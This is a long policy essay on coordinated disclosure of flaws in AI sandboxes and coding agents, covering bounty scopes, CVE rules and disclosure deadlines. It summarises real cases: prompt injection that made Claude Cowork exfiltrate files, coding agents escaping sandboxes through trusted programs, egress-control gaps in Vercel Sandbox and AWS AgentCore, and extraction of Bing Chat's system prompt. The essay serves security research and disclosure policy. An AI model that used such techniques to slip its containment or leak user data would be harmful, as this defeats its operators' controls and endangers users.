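A user who describes a well-built sandbox may have no written promise from Anthropic, although a researcher who reports a dangerous flaw has one. This is odd, because the description would help an attacker much less than the flaw would.

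OpenAI's rules are more reassuring about exploring the sandbox than about publishing what is found there. The code interpreter clause, the README file and the developer's comment that the sandbox held nothing private together make it hard to argue that listing files there is misconduct. But the clause is about running code and doesn't mention publishing the output. The reported ban on using confidential data could also apply if OpenAI had left something sensitive in the sandbox by mistake.

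The Safety Bug Bounty makes this less clear. Willison's 2026 post included internal server names and signs of package collections that ChatGPT didn't yet use. If these count as proprietary information, he could perhaps have reported them for a reward, but then OpenAI's confidentiality rules might have applied to them too. OpenAI might also not consider it a vulnerability that any user can read these settings. The announcement supports either interpretation. In its general disclosure policy, OpenAI welcomes good-faith research but leaves the detailed rules to the bounty page. That policy contains no safe harbor of its own, so it doesn't settle the question either.

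### Google, Microsoft and independent programmes

Google and Microsoft have some of the most developed bug bounty rules on AI. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, classify both among nine "active supporters", vendors that encourage AI reports and explain in detail which ones they want. Google says it has a separate channel for abuse reports because abuse risks are often inherent to product features.

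Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason also applies to someone who looks around their own sandbox. Microsoft publishes a table that rates the severity of common types of AI vulnerability. One of the nine vendors explicitly accepts attacks that might break out of a "sandboxed interpreter" and compromise the system. The study quotes nothing from Google or Microsoft that covers a description of a sandbox with no flaw in it.

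Google accepts reports of model extraction, in which an attacker steals or reconstructs a model, because a model's architecture and weights (the numbers it learned in training) can be sensitive intellectual property. But a user can't learn a model's architecture by listing files in a sandbox.

Prices at an independent programme point the same way. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, from the programme that published Figueroa's post, covers models from many vendors and lists these rewards:

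| Finding | Reward |
|---|---|
| A model's weights or layers | $15,000 |
| Using a model's ability to run code to escape its sandbox | $2,500 |
| A model's system prompt | $100, but not available for any listed model |

A system prompt contains the standing instructions a vendor gives a model. Like a sandbox's configuration, it describes how the vendor set up the product, and users have often extracted and published system prompts. 0DIN has a price for reports of extracted system prompts but currently accepts none for the models it lists, which suggests that they have little value as security findings.

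### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues also studied how common such rules are. They compiled a list of 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches.

Researchers found no public way to report a vulnerability at 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities or products in their policies.

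The 36% figure is too high for the companies that users have been writing about. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling platforms for data science and machine learning. The researchers suggest that outsiders may find those platforms harder to reach and attack. Someone who has explored ChatGPT or Claude has a reporting channel, but it wasn't designed for what they found.

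The researchers then extracted 422 passages about AI from the 48 policies. Two researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages and mostly agreed, so the categories are reasonably reliable. The table shows how often policies included or excluded some of the main types of report.

| Type of report | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
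| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors consistently accept reports of an attacker getting data or permissions they shouldn't have. They most often exclude hallucinations and jailbreaks, and they exclude about half of the harmful outputs they mention. The numbers are small because most of the 48 policies don't mention most of these types of issue.

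The study has no category for a sandbox's internals. The nearest is information disclosure, which the researchers use for AI features that reveal information through unexpected behaviour. Seven of the nine mentions of it are in scope, so some vendors might accept a report that an agent had revealed business information. But an agent isn't behaving unexpectedly when a user asks which version of Linux it is running and it answers correctly.

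Vendors' reasons for excluding reports apply to a design write-up better than the excluded categories do. Eight vendors exclude reports that show no real impact, and seven exclude expected behaviour. Five mention results that nobody can reproduce consistently, four consider the risk low enough to accept, and two say they can't patch the problem.

Safe harbor was also uncommon, appearing in the policies of about 54 companies, a fifth of the total. It appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. The researchers identified it mainly from section headings, so they may have missed promises elsewhere in the policies. Their data end in August 2025, before OpenAI's safety programme and Anthropic's current rules.

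### Which flaws get a public number

Bounty reports are mostly private, so outsiders often learn about a flaw from its CVE number, a shared public identifier. Numbering authorities, often the vendors themselves, assign these numbers under common rules.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. Under these rules, an authority should not assign a CVE number to behaviour that has no effect on security, so a description of a sandbox's architecture does not get one.

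Configuration is harder to classify. The rules recommend treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly when they cause undocumented or surprising security behaviour, but let an authority decide that a well-documented and widely known default isn't a vulnerability. The six extra addresses that Pluto found in Claude Managed Agents come close to the first description, because the settings didn't show them to customers. Unrestricted internet access by default is closer to the second, because Anthropic documents it. The rules state that these decisions take judgement and are likely to cause disputes.

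OpenAI is more restrictive. Its 2025 policy limits CVE numbers to important, exploitable flaws and excludes misconfigurations, informational findings and fixes that only add a layer of defence. OpenAI also generally assigns none to "server-side issues", which would include most flaws in a hosted sandbox. A researcher could therefore receive a large reward for reporting an escape from ChatGPT's sandbox without the flaw getting a CVE number.

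One practical argument for this is that customers can't install a fix on OpenAI's servers, and a CVE number for every repaired problem would lengthen the lists security teams already have to read. But customers may still need to know that their data was at risk. Microsoft (2024) points out that the CVE rules recommend a number if a flaw either could cause significant harm or requires action by others, so a serious flaw qualifies even when customers have nothing to install.

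Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. Cloud companies had previously not disclosed such flaws unless customers needed to act, according to a Microsoft statement quoted by TechBriefly (2025). Google Cloud has a similar policy, SecurityWeek reports, and uses a special tag for flaws that customers don't need to fix.

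These records can be useful even after a flaw is fixed. In May 2026, Microsoft published one for a maximum-severity flaw in Azure DevOps, its hosted service for software teams, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Security Point Break (2026) notes that customers could still check their logs and settings. It also mentions an earlier flaw in Power Pages, Microsoft's website builder, that attackers had exploited before Microsoft fixed it. When that happens, customers need to find out whether they were attacked.

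Anthropic's approach to flaws in hosted services is less settled. Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) in July 2026, and *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that its remit includes services as well as software. Anthropic can therefore assign a CVE number to a flaw in a hosted sandbox, but it may choose not to.

Some flaws in local agents are already on public record. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists one in Claude Code, caused by an overly broad list of commands that could run without asking the user because they were considered safe. GitHub, the code-hosting company, assigned the flaw its identifying number and rated its severity as high. Users needed the record because they were running the software themselves, although Anthropic had forced old versions to update.

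A researcher who wants a CVE number for a flaw doesn't always depend on the vendor. A numbering authority must offer a way to request one without terms that would prevent publication of the record. If it accepts requests only under such terms, it loses the right to decide first whether to assign a number, and the researcher can go to another authority. This helps researchers who find a real flaw in a hosted sandbox but can't get the vendor to acknowledge it publicly.

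The lack of CVE numbers for OpenAI's hosted sandboxes is therefore very weak evidence that they have no flaws. Unless OpenAI publishes an account of a repaired flaw, the only public record may be a blog post by the person who found it.

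## How does coordinated disclosure work when the finding is a real flaw?

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the vendor first and publishes later. The main disagreement is over how long to wait. Most deadlines have been between 45 and 90 days, but Google's bug-hunting team and Anthropic are both shortening theirs, in some cases to 30 days, because AI models now find flaws so quickly.

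### From report to advisory

*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is a recent guide to the process for vendors. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the National Security Agency and with agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. Finders can also use it to see what they should expect.

1. The finder sends a private report that describes the flaw and its likely impact, with evidence that it is real. Vendors should keep these reports apart from customer support, where staff may overlook them or reveal them by accident.
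2. The vendor acknowledges the report, for example within two to three business days.
3. The vendor's staff confirm the flaw and judge how serious it is. CISA warns them not to assume that customers have followed the vendor's security advice.
4. The vendor develops a fix, lets the finder check it, and looks for similar flaws elsewhere in the product.
5. The two sides settle on a publication date, which they can move if the fix needs more time.
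6. The vendor publishes an advisory that explains the flaw and what customers should do, on a page that anyone can read without logging in. The finder can publish a fuller account then or later.

CISA advises vendors against blanket non-disclosure agreements and against silent fixes, in which the vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it. Users are much less likely to install an update if they don't know it fixes a security flaw.

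ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for this process, is for vendors of both products and services (ISO/IEC, 2018), so it covers hosted sandboxes as well as local ones. The contents list from DIN, the German standards body, covers much the same steps, from acknowledging a report to publishing an advisory. A revision, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes*, has been under way since October 2025. Because the standard is written for vendors, a finder can cite it when a vendor behaves badly, but it doesn't specify how long the finder should wait.

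If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case and then contact the vendor. Some finders don't use a coordinator and publish after warning the vendor.

### The usual deadlines

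Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It also rejects waiting for a fix before publishing, because finders who see no progress often publish anyway to force the vendor to act.

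CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range for disclosure deadlines and recommends treating any deadline as the start of a negotiation.

Project Zero, the Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, negotiates much less. Since 2021 it had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the extra 30 days were ending immediately. The 90-day limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

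Under the new limit, Project Zero publishes on day 90 even if the vendor fixes the flaw earlier. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the example of a fix released on day 47, which leaves users 43 days to update before publication. If the vendor takes all 90 days, users have no time to update before then. The limit is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Project Zero has granted only five exceptions in 12 years.

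Silvanovich gives three reasons for the change. AI makes attackers more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is fixing it. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so keeping the details quiet after the fix is released protects few people. And Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves no time to argue with vendors about each one.

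The vendors consulted worried that cutting the deadline immediately would expose flaws they couldn't yet fix. Some might also rush to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or give up on meeting the deadline. Silvanovich phased in the change for these reasons.

### Does the threat of publication make vendors faster?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested this with data from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors of open-source software patched faster than others, and all vendors patched severe flaws faster. Vendors also patched faster when CERT/CC was involved, perhaps because it had better contacts at the vendors and its analysis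 helped them.

The 29-day reduction isn't a good argument for publishing immediately. Suppose a vendor would need 90 days to fix a flaw that only it and the finder know about. If immediate publication cuts this to 61 days, attackers have 61 days to exploit a public, unfixed flaw. A publication deadline may put some of the same pressure on the vendor without that exposure. However, Arora and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure itself, and the threat of disclosure may have a smaller effect.

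The precise numbers also make the result look more certain than it is. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the data from 2001 to 2003 and presented the curve as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. A raw plot can mislead, because flaws that become public early may be less serious than those finders report privately. But the plot means that the result depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for such differences.

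Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute later analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. They found that releasing exploit code before a patch gave attackers a head start and did not make companies treat the fix as more urgent. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a finder can put pressure on a vendor by announcing that a flaw exists, and adding the exploit mostly helps attackers.

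### Why hosted and local sandboxes need different delays

A fix to a hosted sandbox protects all users at once, while a fix to a local one protects each user only after they update. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare the same flaw in both settings, assuming the vendor needs 20 days to produce a fix.

| Day | Hosted sandbox | Local sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finder reports the flaw | Finder reports the flaw |
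| 2 | Vendor acknowledges the report | Vendor acknowledges the report |
| 7 | Vendor confirms the flaw and switches off the affected feature, if it can | Vendor confirms the flaw |
| 20 | Vendor installs the fix for everyone | Vendor releases an update and a short advisory |
| 21–27 | Finder tests the fix, and vendor searches its logs for earlier attacks | Some users update, and attackers study the update |
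| 28 | Both publish the details | More users update |
| 50 | | Finder publishes the details |

Once the vendor has fixed its hosted service, waiting a week before publishing gives it time to warn any customers whose data an attacker took. After that, there is little reason to wait, since attackers can no longer use the flaw against that service.

The 30 days after the local fix are more controversial. If Silvanovich is right, a capable attacker will have worked out the flaw by day 21, and withholding the details mainly keeps users from understanding how urgent the update is. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details of flaws in other people's software, so that users have time to install the patch. The delay probably stops some less capable attackers, but fewer now that AI can do the analysis for them. The short advisory on day 20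 is therefore important, and automatic updates would help more than either the advisory or the delay.

This problem doesn't arise in the same way for a hosted sandbox, because the vendor never releases the repaired code for attackers to study. But that also makes it harder for outsiders to confirm the repair. Silvanovich mentions code that vendors don't ship to users as a particular source of arguments over whether they have fixed a flaw.

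In practice, local fixes often take longer than 20 days. *Prompt Injection Leads To RCE And Sandbox Escape In Antigravity*, by danusminimus, gives the dates for a flaw in one of Google's coding tools. Google acknowledged the report on 7 January 2026, the day it arrived, accepted it on 24 January and marked it as fixed on 28 February, after 52 days. The same researcher reported a flaw in the AI code editor Cursor on 11 August 2025. According to the researcher's write-up, *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors*, Cursor called it a "systemic issue" and released a fix in January 2026, at least 143 days later and too late for every deadline above.

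Vercel repaired a serious flaw in its web hosting in February 2026 by updating its whole platform, and told developers they did not need to do anything, according to IT Brief Asia's *AI uncovers 'SvelteSpill' flaw in Vercel SvelteKit apps* (2026). The operator of a hosted sandbox can also fix a flaw without users having to act, though Vercel's flaw wasn't in a sandbox.

### Pillar Security and four coding agents

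On 20 July 2026, the security company Pillar began publishing seven findings about coding agents that run on a developer's own computer. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) explain in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that the agents usually didn't have to break the sandbox directly. They could affect the rest of the computer through other programs that trusted their work. Pillar had spent several months on the research, and most of the vendors' fixes were in place when it published.

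| Product | Findings | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 3 | Fixed |
| Codex | 1 | Fixed, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | 1 | Fixed |
| Antigravity | 2 | Google accepted both as valid but downgraded them |

Google told Pillar that the Antigravity flaws were difficult to exploit. In one case, it said an attacker would have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. Pillar objected that developers trust unfamiliar projects every day. Google praised the reports as "of exceptional quality" but, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, did not patch either flaw.

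Google has a point about severity, because a flaw that works only after the developer has trusted a project is less serious than one that works before they are asked, like those Anthropic fixed in Claude Code. That could justify a smaller reward or a slower fix. It is a weaker reason for not fixing the flaw at all, because the sandbox exists partly to limit the damage when a developer trusts the wrong thing.

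Severity is also a poor guide to when a finder should publish. Silvanovich, who works for Google too, argues that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Once Google had decided not to patch, Pillar had little to gain by waiting. But these tools run on users' own machines, so publishing detailed posts about the two unpatched flaws left Antigravity users to protect themselves, mainly by being careful about which projects they opened.

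### AIR and Vercel Sandbox

AIR, the startup that found a gap in Vercel Sandbox's egress control, published its research on 12 October 2026, before Vercel had a fix. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to her request for comment, so only AIR's account of the exchange is public. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out, and it thought the flaw had been there for a long time.

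Nobody seems to have disputed the severity. Vercel had recently run a hacking challenge that asked researchers to look for this kind of problem. Its post announcing the challenge warned that an agent can escape containment if the designers have overlooked a single network path. The challenge ran from 18 August to 1 September and offered up to $50,000 for each vulnerability, including ways around the network restrictions, according to Techzine's *Vercel offers $1 million for hacking its AI sandbox*. AIR published about six weeks after the challenge closed.

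Whether AIR waited long enough depends on when it first told Vercel, and Smalley's article doesn't give that date. The case for publishing early was weaker than usual because Vercel hosts the service, so customers couldn't install a fix themselves, and Vercel already seemed to be looking for one. A warning would still let customers remove passwords and private data from their sandboxes, which would help if they had been relying on the list of approved addresses. But AIR could have given that warning without explaining how the flaw worked.

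### Files leaving Claude Cowork

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 with a flaw it already knew about. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude's chat service and reported it in October 2025. Anthropic first dismissed the report, then confirmed on 30 October that it was a valid security concern. Two days after the Cowork launch, the security company PromptArmor showed that the same flaw let an attacker take files from a Cowork user's folder.

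PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* explains that the company published at once because it wanted people to know what an attack could look like. It notes that Anthropic had warned users about the risk and advised them not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, but had also encouraged them to use it to organise their desktops. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that, within days, Anthropic had acknowledged the problem and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

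The disagreement was more about whether a warning was enough than about the severity rating. Anthropic's warning relied on users to recognise suspicious actions, but Cowork was meant for people without technical training, who would have trouble doing that. PromptArmor had the stronger argument. It published about eleven weeks after Anthropic confirmed the original report, later than CERT/CC would have but sooner than Project Zero. But it published the attack step by step, which was more detail than ordinary users needed and quite useful to attackers.

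In May, Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude described the flaw and credited an unnamed third party. The company had assumed that every address on its approved list was safe, without considering everything an agent could do at each one. It had to put the fix inside the virtual machine on the user's computer, because Cowork requests looked like any other customer's when they reached its servers. So a company can't always fix a local sandbox from its servers, even when it runs the service the sandbox connects to.

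Anthropic describes the technical mistake frankly, and its account is useful to other developers. But the account presents the flaw as a risk the company had missed, and its discussion of the case omits Rehberger's earlier report. Anthropic's handling of that report contributed to the delay as much as the design did.

### When the vendor says the sandbox works as designed

Anthropic wrote about Cowork, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The egress control had correctly enforced a rule that was wrong. A finder could honestly report such a problem as a flaw, and the vendor could honestly reply that its product works as designed.

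AWS gave roughly that reply about Bedrock AgentCore, a service that hosts agents. The security company BeyondTrust reported that code in the service's "Sandbox mode" could still communicate with the outside. AWS decided against a permanent code fix and changed its documentation instead, according to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*. The documentation now describes the mode as having limited external network access, and AWS recommends a different mode to customers who need stricter isolation. BeyondTrust's findings became public on 16 March 2026.

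When a vendor says in writing that it won't fix a finding, the main reason to delay publication mostly disappears, because the delay is meant to give the vendor time to prepare a fix. A vendor that says the finding isn't a flaw also can't reasonably ask the finder to keep it secret as one. Publication helps customers too, since they may have chosen their settings believing the boundary was tighter than it is.

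The finder still has good reasons to give the vendor short notice before publishing. The vendor's first answer may be wrong, as Anthropic's was in October 2025, and a second person at the company may read the report differently. The vendor may also want to correct its documentation on the same day, so that customers who read about the problem can also read what to do. Other companies may have copied the design and not know they are affected. One or two weeks is usually enough, and the finder can leave out the working exploit, which customers don't need to change a setting.

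The established policies mostly avoid the question by letting the deadline run. CERT/CC publishes after 45 days even when the vendor disagrees with its assessment, and prints the vendor's statement alongside its own. Project Zero will no longer let its timing depend on whether a flaw counts as fixed. A finder who follows either example doesn't have to win the argument with the vendor, only wait for the date. (The finder may still lose a bounty or the protection of safe harbor by publishing without permission.)

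Google, by contrast, accepted the flaws in Antigravity and disputed only their importance. It might still have decided to fix them, so a finder who gets that answer has more reason to wait until the deadline to publish.

### How AI is changing the deadlines

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. The projects had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629, or about 12% of those reported. The models had flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws, and outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they had checked. The published flaws include one in Firecracker and one in runc, two engines that agent sandboxes rely on.

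Some of the unpatched reports were only days old, so the share patched will rise above 12%. Still, AI is finding flaws much faster than people are fixing them. That could justify longer deadlines, because maintainers need more time, or shorter ones, because attackers can find the same flaws.

OpenAI set no deadline for other companies in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) because it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to resolve. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's consent. It reserves the right to publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the vendor hasn't acted diligently or the public interest requires it. It may also publish when it and the vendor disagree about severity or the patch.

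Anthropic came to the opposite conclusion in November 2026, favoring shorter deadlines. The old 90-day limit was based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, but Anthropic now sees this happening more often. It also argues that models can help maintainers write fixes faster. Anthropic had more than a year's extra evidence, and Project Zero has reported the same trend, so shorter deadlines seem better supported. But they suit a company with paid security staff more than a volunteer project with dozens of reports waiting.

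Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 extra days, starting in January 2027. Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can, agrees on a manageable pace before sending many reports, and usually accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is. If attackers are using the flaw, it aims for a seven-day deadline and may add seven more days. If a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

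Anthropic has found its own deadlines hard to keep. When it announced the new limits, some serious flaws were still unpublished after the old 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

Companies are also trying to increase the number of people who can fix flaws. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. Akrites gives important open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process.

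### What the companies ask of outsiders

Both companies keep more freedom for themselves when they find a flaw than they give to outsiders who find one in their products.

| Who finds the flaw, and where | Deadline for the vendor | Do the terms let the finder publish without the vendor's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in others' software | 30 or 45 days from January 2027 | Yes, after the deadline |
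| Outsiders, in Anthropic's products | None | No |
| OpenAI, in others' software | None | Yes, in the circumstances it lists |
| Outsiders, in OpenAI's products | None that binds OpenAI | Not while it is working on a fix |

The difference is largest at Anthropic, where an outsider may wait indefinitely for written permission. Meanwhile, Anthropic's bounty terms allow it to share the report's contents with third parties to deal with the flaw.

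OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for the flaws it reports or for those reported to it, which is more consistent. But it reserves the right to decide when another vendor has been too slow, and doesn't offer outsiders the same right. It also generally stays out of other companies' bounty programmes, so it rarely has to accept confidentiality terms like its own.

Some differences are reasonable. Anthropic's staff or outside experts generally check a finding before Anthropic reports it, while a vendor receives many reports from strangers, some written by AI and never tested. Silvanovich agrees that vendors can treat poor reports differently. This justifies asking outsiders for a working proof of concept, as Anthropic does, but not an unlimited wait once Anthropic has confirmed the flaw, especially in a hosted sandbox.

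## How have AI companies treated outsiders who test their products?

AI companies have mostly tolerated outsiders who test their products, and have sometimes changed a product or policy in response. But several companies have suspended testers' accounts, and OpenAI has threatened to cut off users who asked about a model's hidden reasoning. Evaluators chosen by the companies get far more access, and in return accept limits on what they can publish.

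Most of this testing examined how models behave and had little to do with sandboxes. It still matters to people who write about sandboxes, because they need accounts with the same companies and could lose them in the same way.

### Bing Chat's hidden instructions, 2023

Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model, on 7 February 2023. Within about a day, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got it to print its system prompt. The prompt set rules for the assistant's tone and searches, and included Microsoft's internal name for it, Sydney, which it was supposed to keep secret. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained nearly the same text by a different method, so the model was unlikely to have made it up.

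Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the instructions were genuine and said it was still adjusting them. Liu's original request soon stopped working, though he suspected Microsoft had only tweaked a filter. Microsoft also capped the length of conversations later that month, but because long chats had produced strange and hostile answers.

At least one vendor now publishes such instructions itself. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024.

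### A public exercise at DEF CON, 2023

That August, eight companies supplied models for a public red teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, an AI security community, organised it with other nonprofits and White House support. About 2,200 people took part in 50-minute sessions, trying, for example, to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number or state something false. The organisers counted more than 17,000 conversations and accepted roughly 15% of them as successful.

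The companies saw the results first, and a public report didn't come out until 2024. Participants weren't told which company's model they were testing, so it was hard for them to publish findings about a particular product.

The organisers changed the format in 2024, when 495 people tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose weights anyone can download. Testers could earn money by showing that the institute's documentation needed to describe the model's purpose, abilities or dangers more clearly. This work is more like a good sandbox write-up, because it corrects what users believe about a product even if the tester hasn't broken anything.

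### Warnings about o1's reasoning, 2024

OpenAI was less welcoming in September 2024, when it released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. ChatGPT showed users a summary of the reasoning and hid the original. OpenAI said it made this choice after considering the user experience, its competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the original reasoning.

Users immediately tried to see the original. Some claimed to have extracted parts of it, but nobody confirmed this at the time. OpenAI emailed several of them, telling them to stop and warning that they could lose access to the model for further violations. Some users reported getting a warning just for mentioning the model's "reasoning trace". Figueroa, who had explored ChatGPT's sandbox that May, also received a warning and complained that it got in the way of his safety research.

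In February 2025 OpenAI began to show fuller summaries of its models' reasoning, though still not the original text. DeepSeek had just released a model that displayed its reasoning in full, so competition probably influenced this change more than the users' complaints did.

The warnings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI telling users that they are free to explore its sandbox. The company probably guards the hidden reasoning more closely because competitors could use it to train their own models.

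### Suspended accounts

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. It omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

The one case the paper describes involves Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors, found that the generator had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. The company gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts.

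Midjourney also made its terms of service harsher, warning users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

This evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how often. Outsiders can't check the anonymous cases, and Longpre and colleagues add that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its rules. Their account of the wider effects comes from informal discussions among researchers who had chosen to do this work, so it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

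Those researchers said the risk of suspension had changed their work. Some picked milder subjects, such as text instead of images. Some shared their results only with close contacts, so fewer people could check or use them. Meta's Llama models were popular partly because researchers could download them and had no account to lose.

A suspended researcher often had no way to object. Of the seven companies whose policies Longpre and colleagues compared, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation for enforcing a rule.

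No AI company is known to have suspended anyone for publishing a sandbox write-up. The companies may tolerate the write-ups, or they may not have noticed most of them.

### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their products in good faith and follow their disclosure policies.

The first is a *legal safe harbor*. The company would promise not to sue or threaten to sue, and would waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. Most importantly, the company can't be the only judge of good faith. Anthropic and Meta both reserved that decision for themselves at the time, and Anthropic's 2026 bounty rules still do.

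The second is a *technical safe harbor*, which protects the researcher's account. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, even research that is against its interests. There are two ways to do this:

- *Review before the research.* A university, nonprofit or public body approves researchers and gives them access that the company can trace. If someone misuses this access, the organisation that approved them is responsible.
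- *Review after a suspension.* Researchers register their plans in advance. If the company's systems flag an account, staff compare its activity with the registered plan. A suspended researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

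Longpre and colleagues released the proposal with an open letter signed by hundreds of researchers, practitioners and advocates. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although exactly what these terms covered remained unclear. Cohere allowed stress testing if people reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise.

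The technical safe harbor would give less protection to many of the people who have written about sandboxes. One test for keeping a flagged account open is whether it belongs to a recognised research institution. Willison works independently and AprilNEA's team is building a potential competitor, so neither would clearly qualify. Someone who looks around a sandbox on impulse also won't have registered a plan.

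### Would bad actors claim protection?

Longpre and colleagues respond to an objection companies might raise, that people with bad intentions would pretend to be researchers, though they don't quote any company raising it. They say protection would depend on what people had done, whatever they called themselves. A company could still sue someone who had broken the rules by stealing data or publishing a dangerous exploit without notice.

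This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court examines a person's conduct after the event. It is weaker for suspensions, because a company may have to decide within minutes, and a researcher testing whether a model will help make a weapon may type the same words as someone who wants the weapon.

Longpre and colleagues accept that malicious users are hard to tell from honest researchers, so they suggest registration and appeals. To register, a malicious user would need a plausible plan and an institution willing to vouch for it. Appeals let the company suspend an account first and investigate later, but an honest researcher might lose several weeks of work. They acknowledge that the proposal needs more evidence on these trade-offs and a fuller response to its critics.

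The objection is weaker for someone who only describes a sandbox. Asking which operating system is running looks nothing like asking for help with a weapon, and a company that suspended people for it would also suspend ordinary programmers. The objection is stronger when somebody tests the network controls, as Pluto Security did, because an attacker would do much the same.

### From protecting researchers to handling their reports

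In 2025, many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which focuses on what happens after somebody finds a flaw. It recommends a standard form for reports and rules for researchers to follow. It also recommends that companies accept reports about a broad range of AI flaws and protect the people who send them. The paper defines "flaw" broadly, to include unsafe or otherwise undesirable model behaviour as well as security defects.

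Its third recommendation is a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because the same weakness often appears in several companies' models. Such a system would suit sandboxes too, since several vendors use Firecracker, for example, and a finding about one vendor's setup may apply to others who don't know about it.

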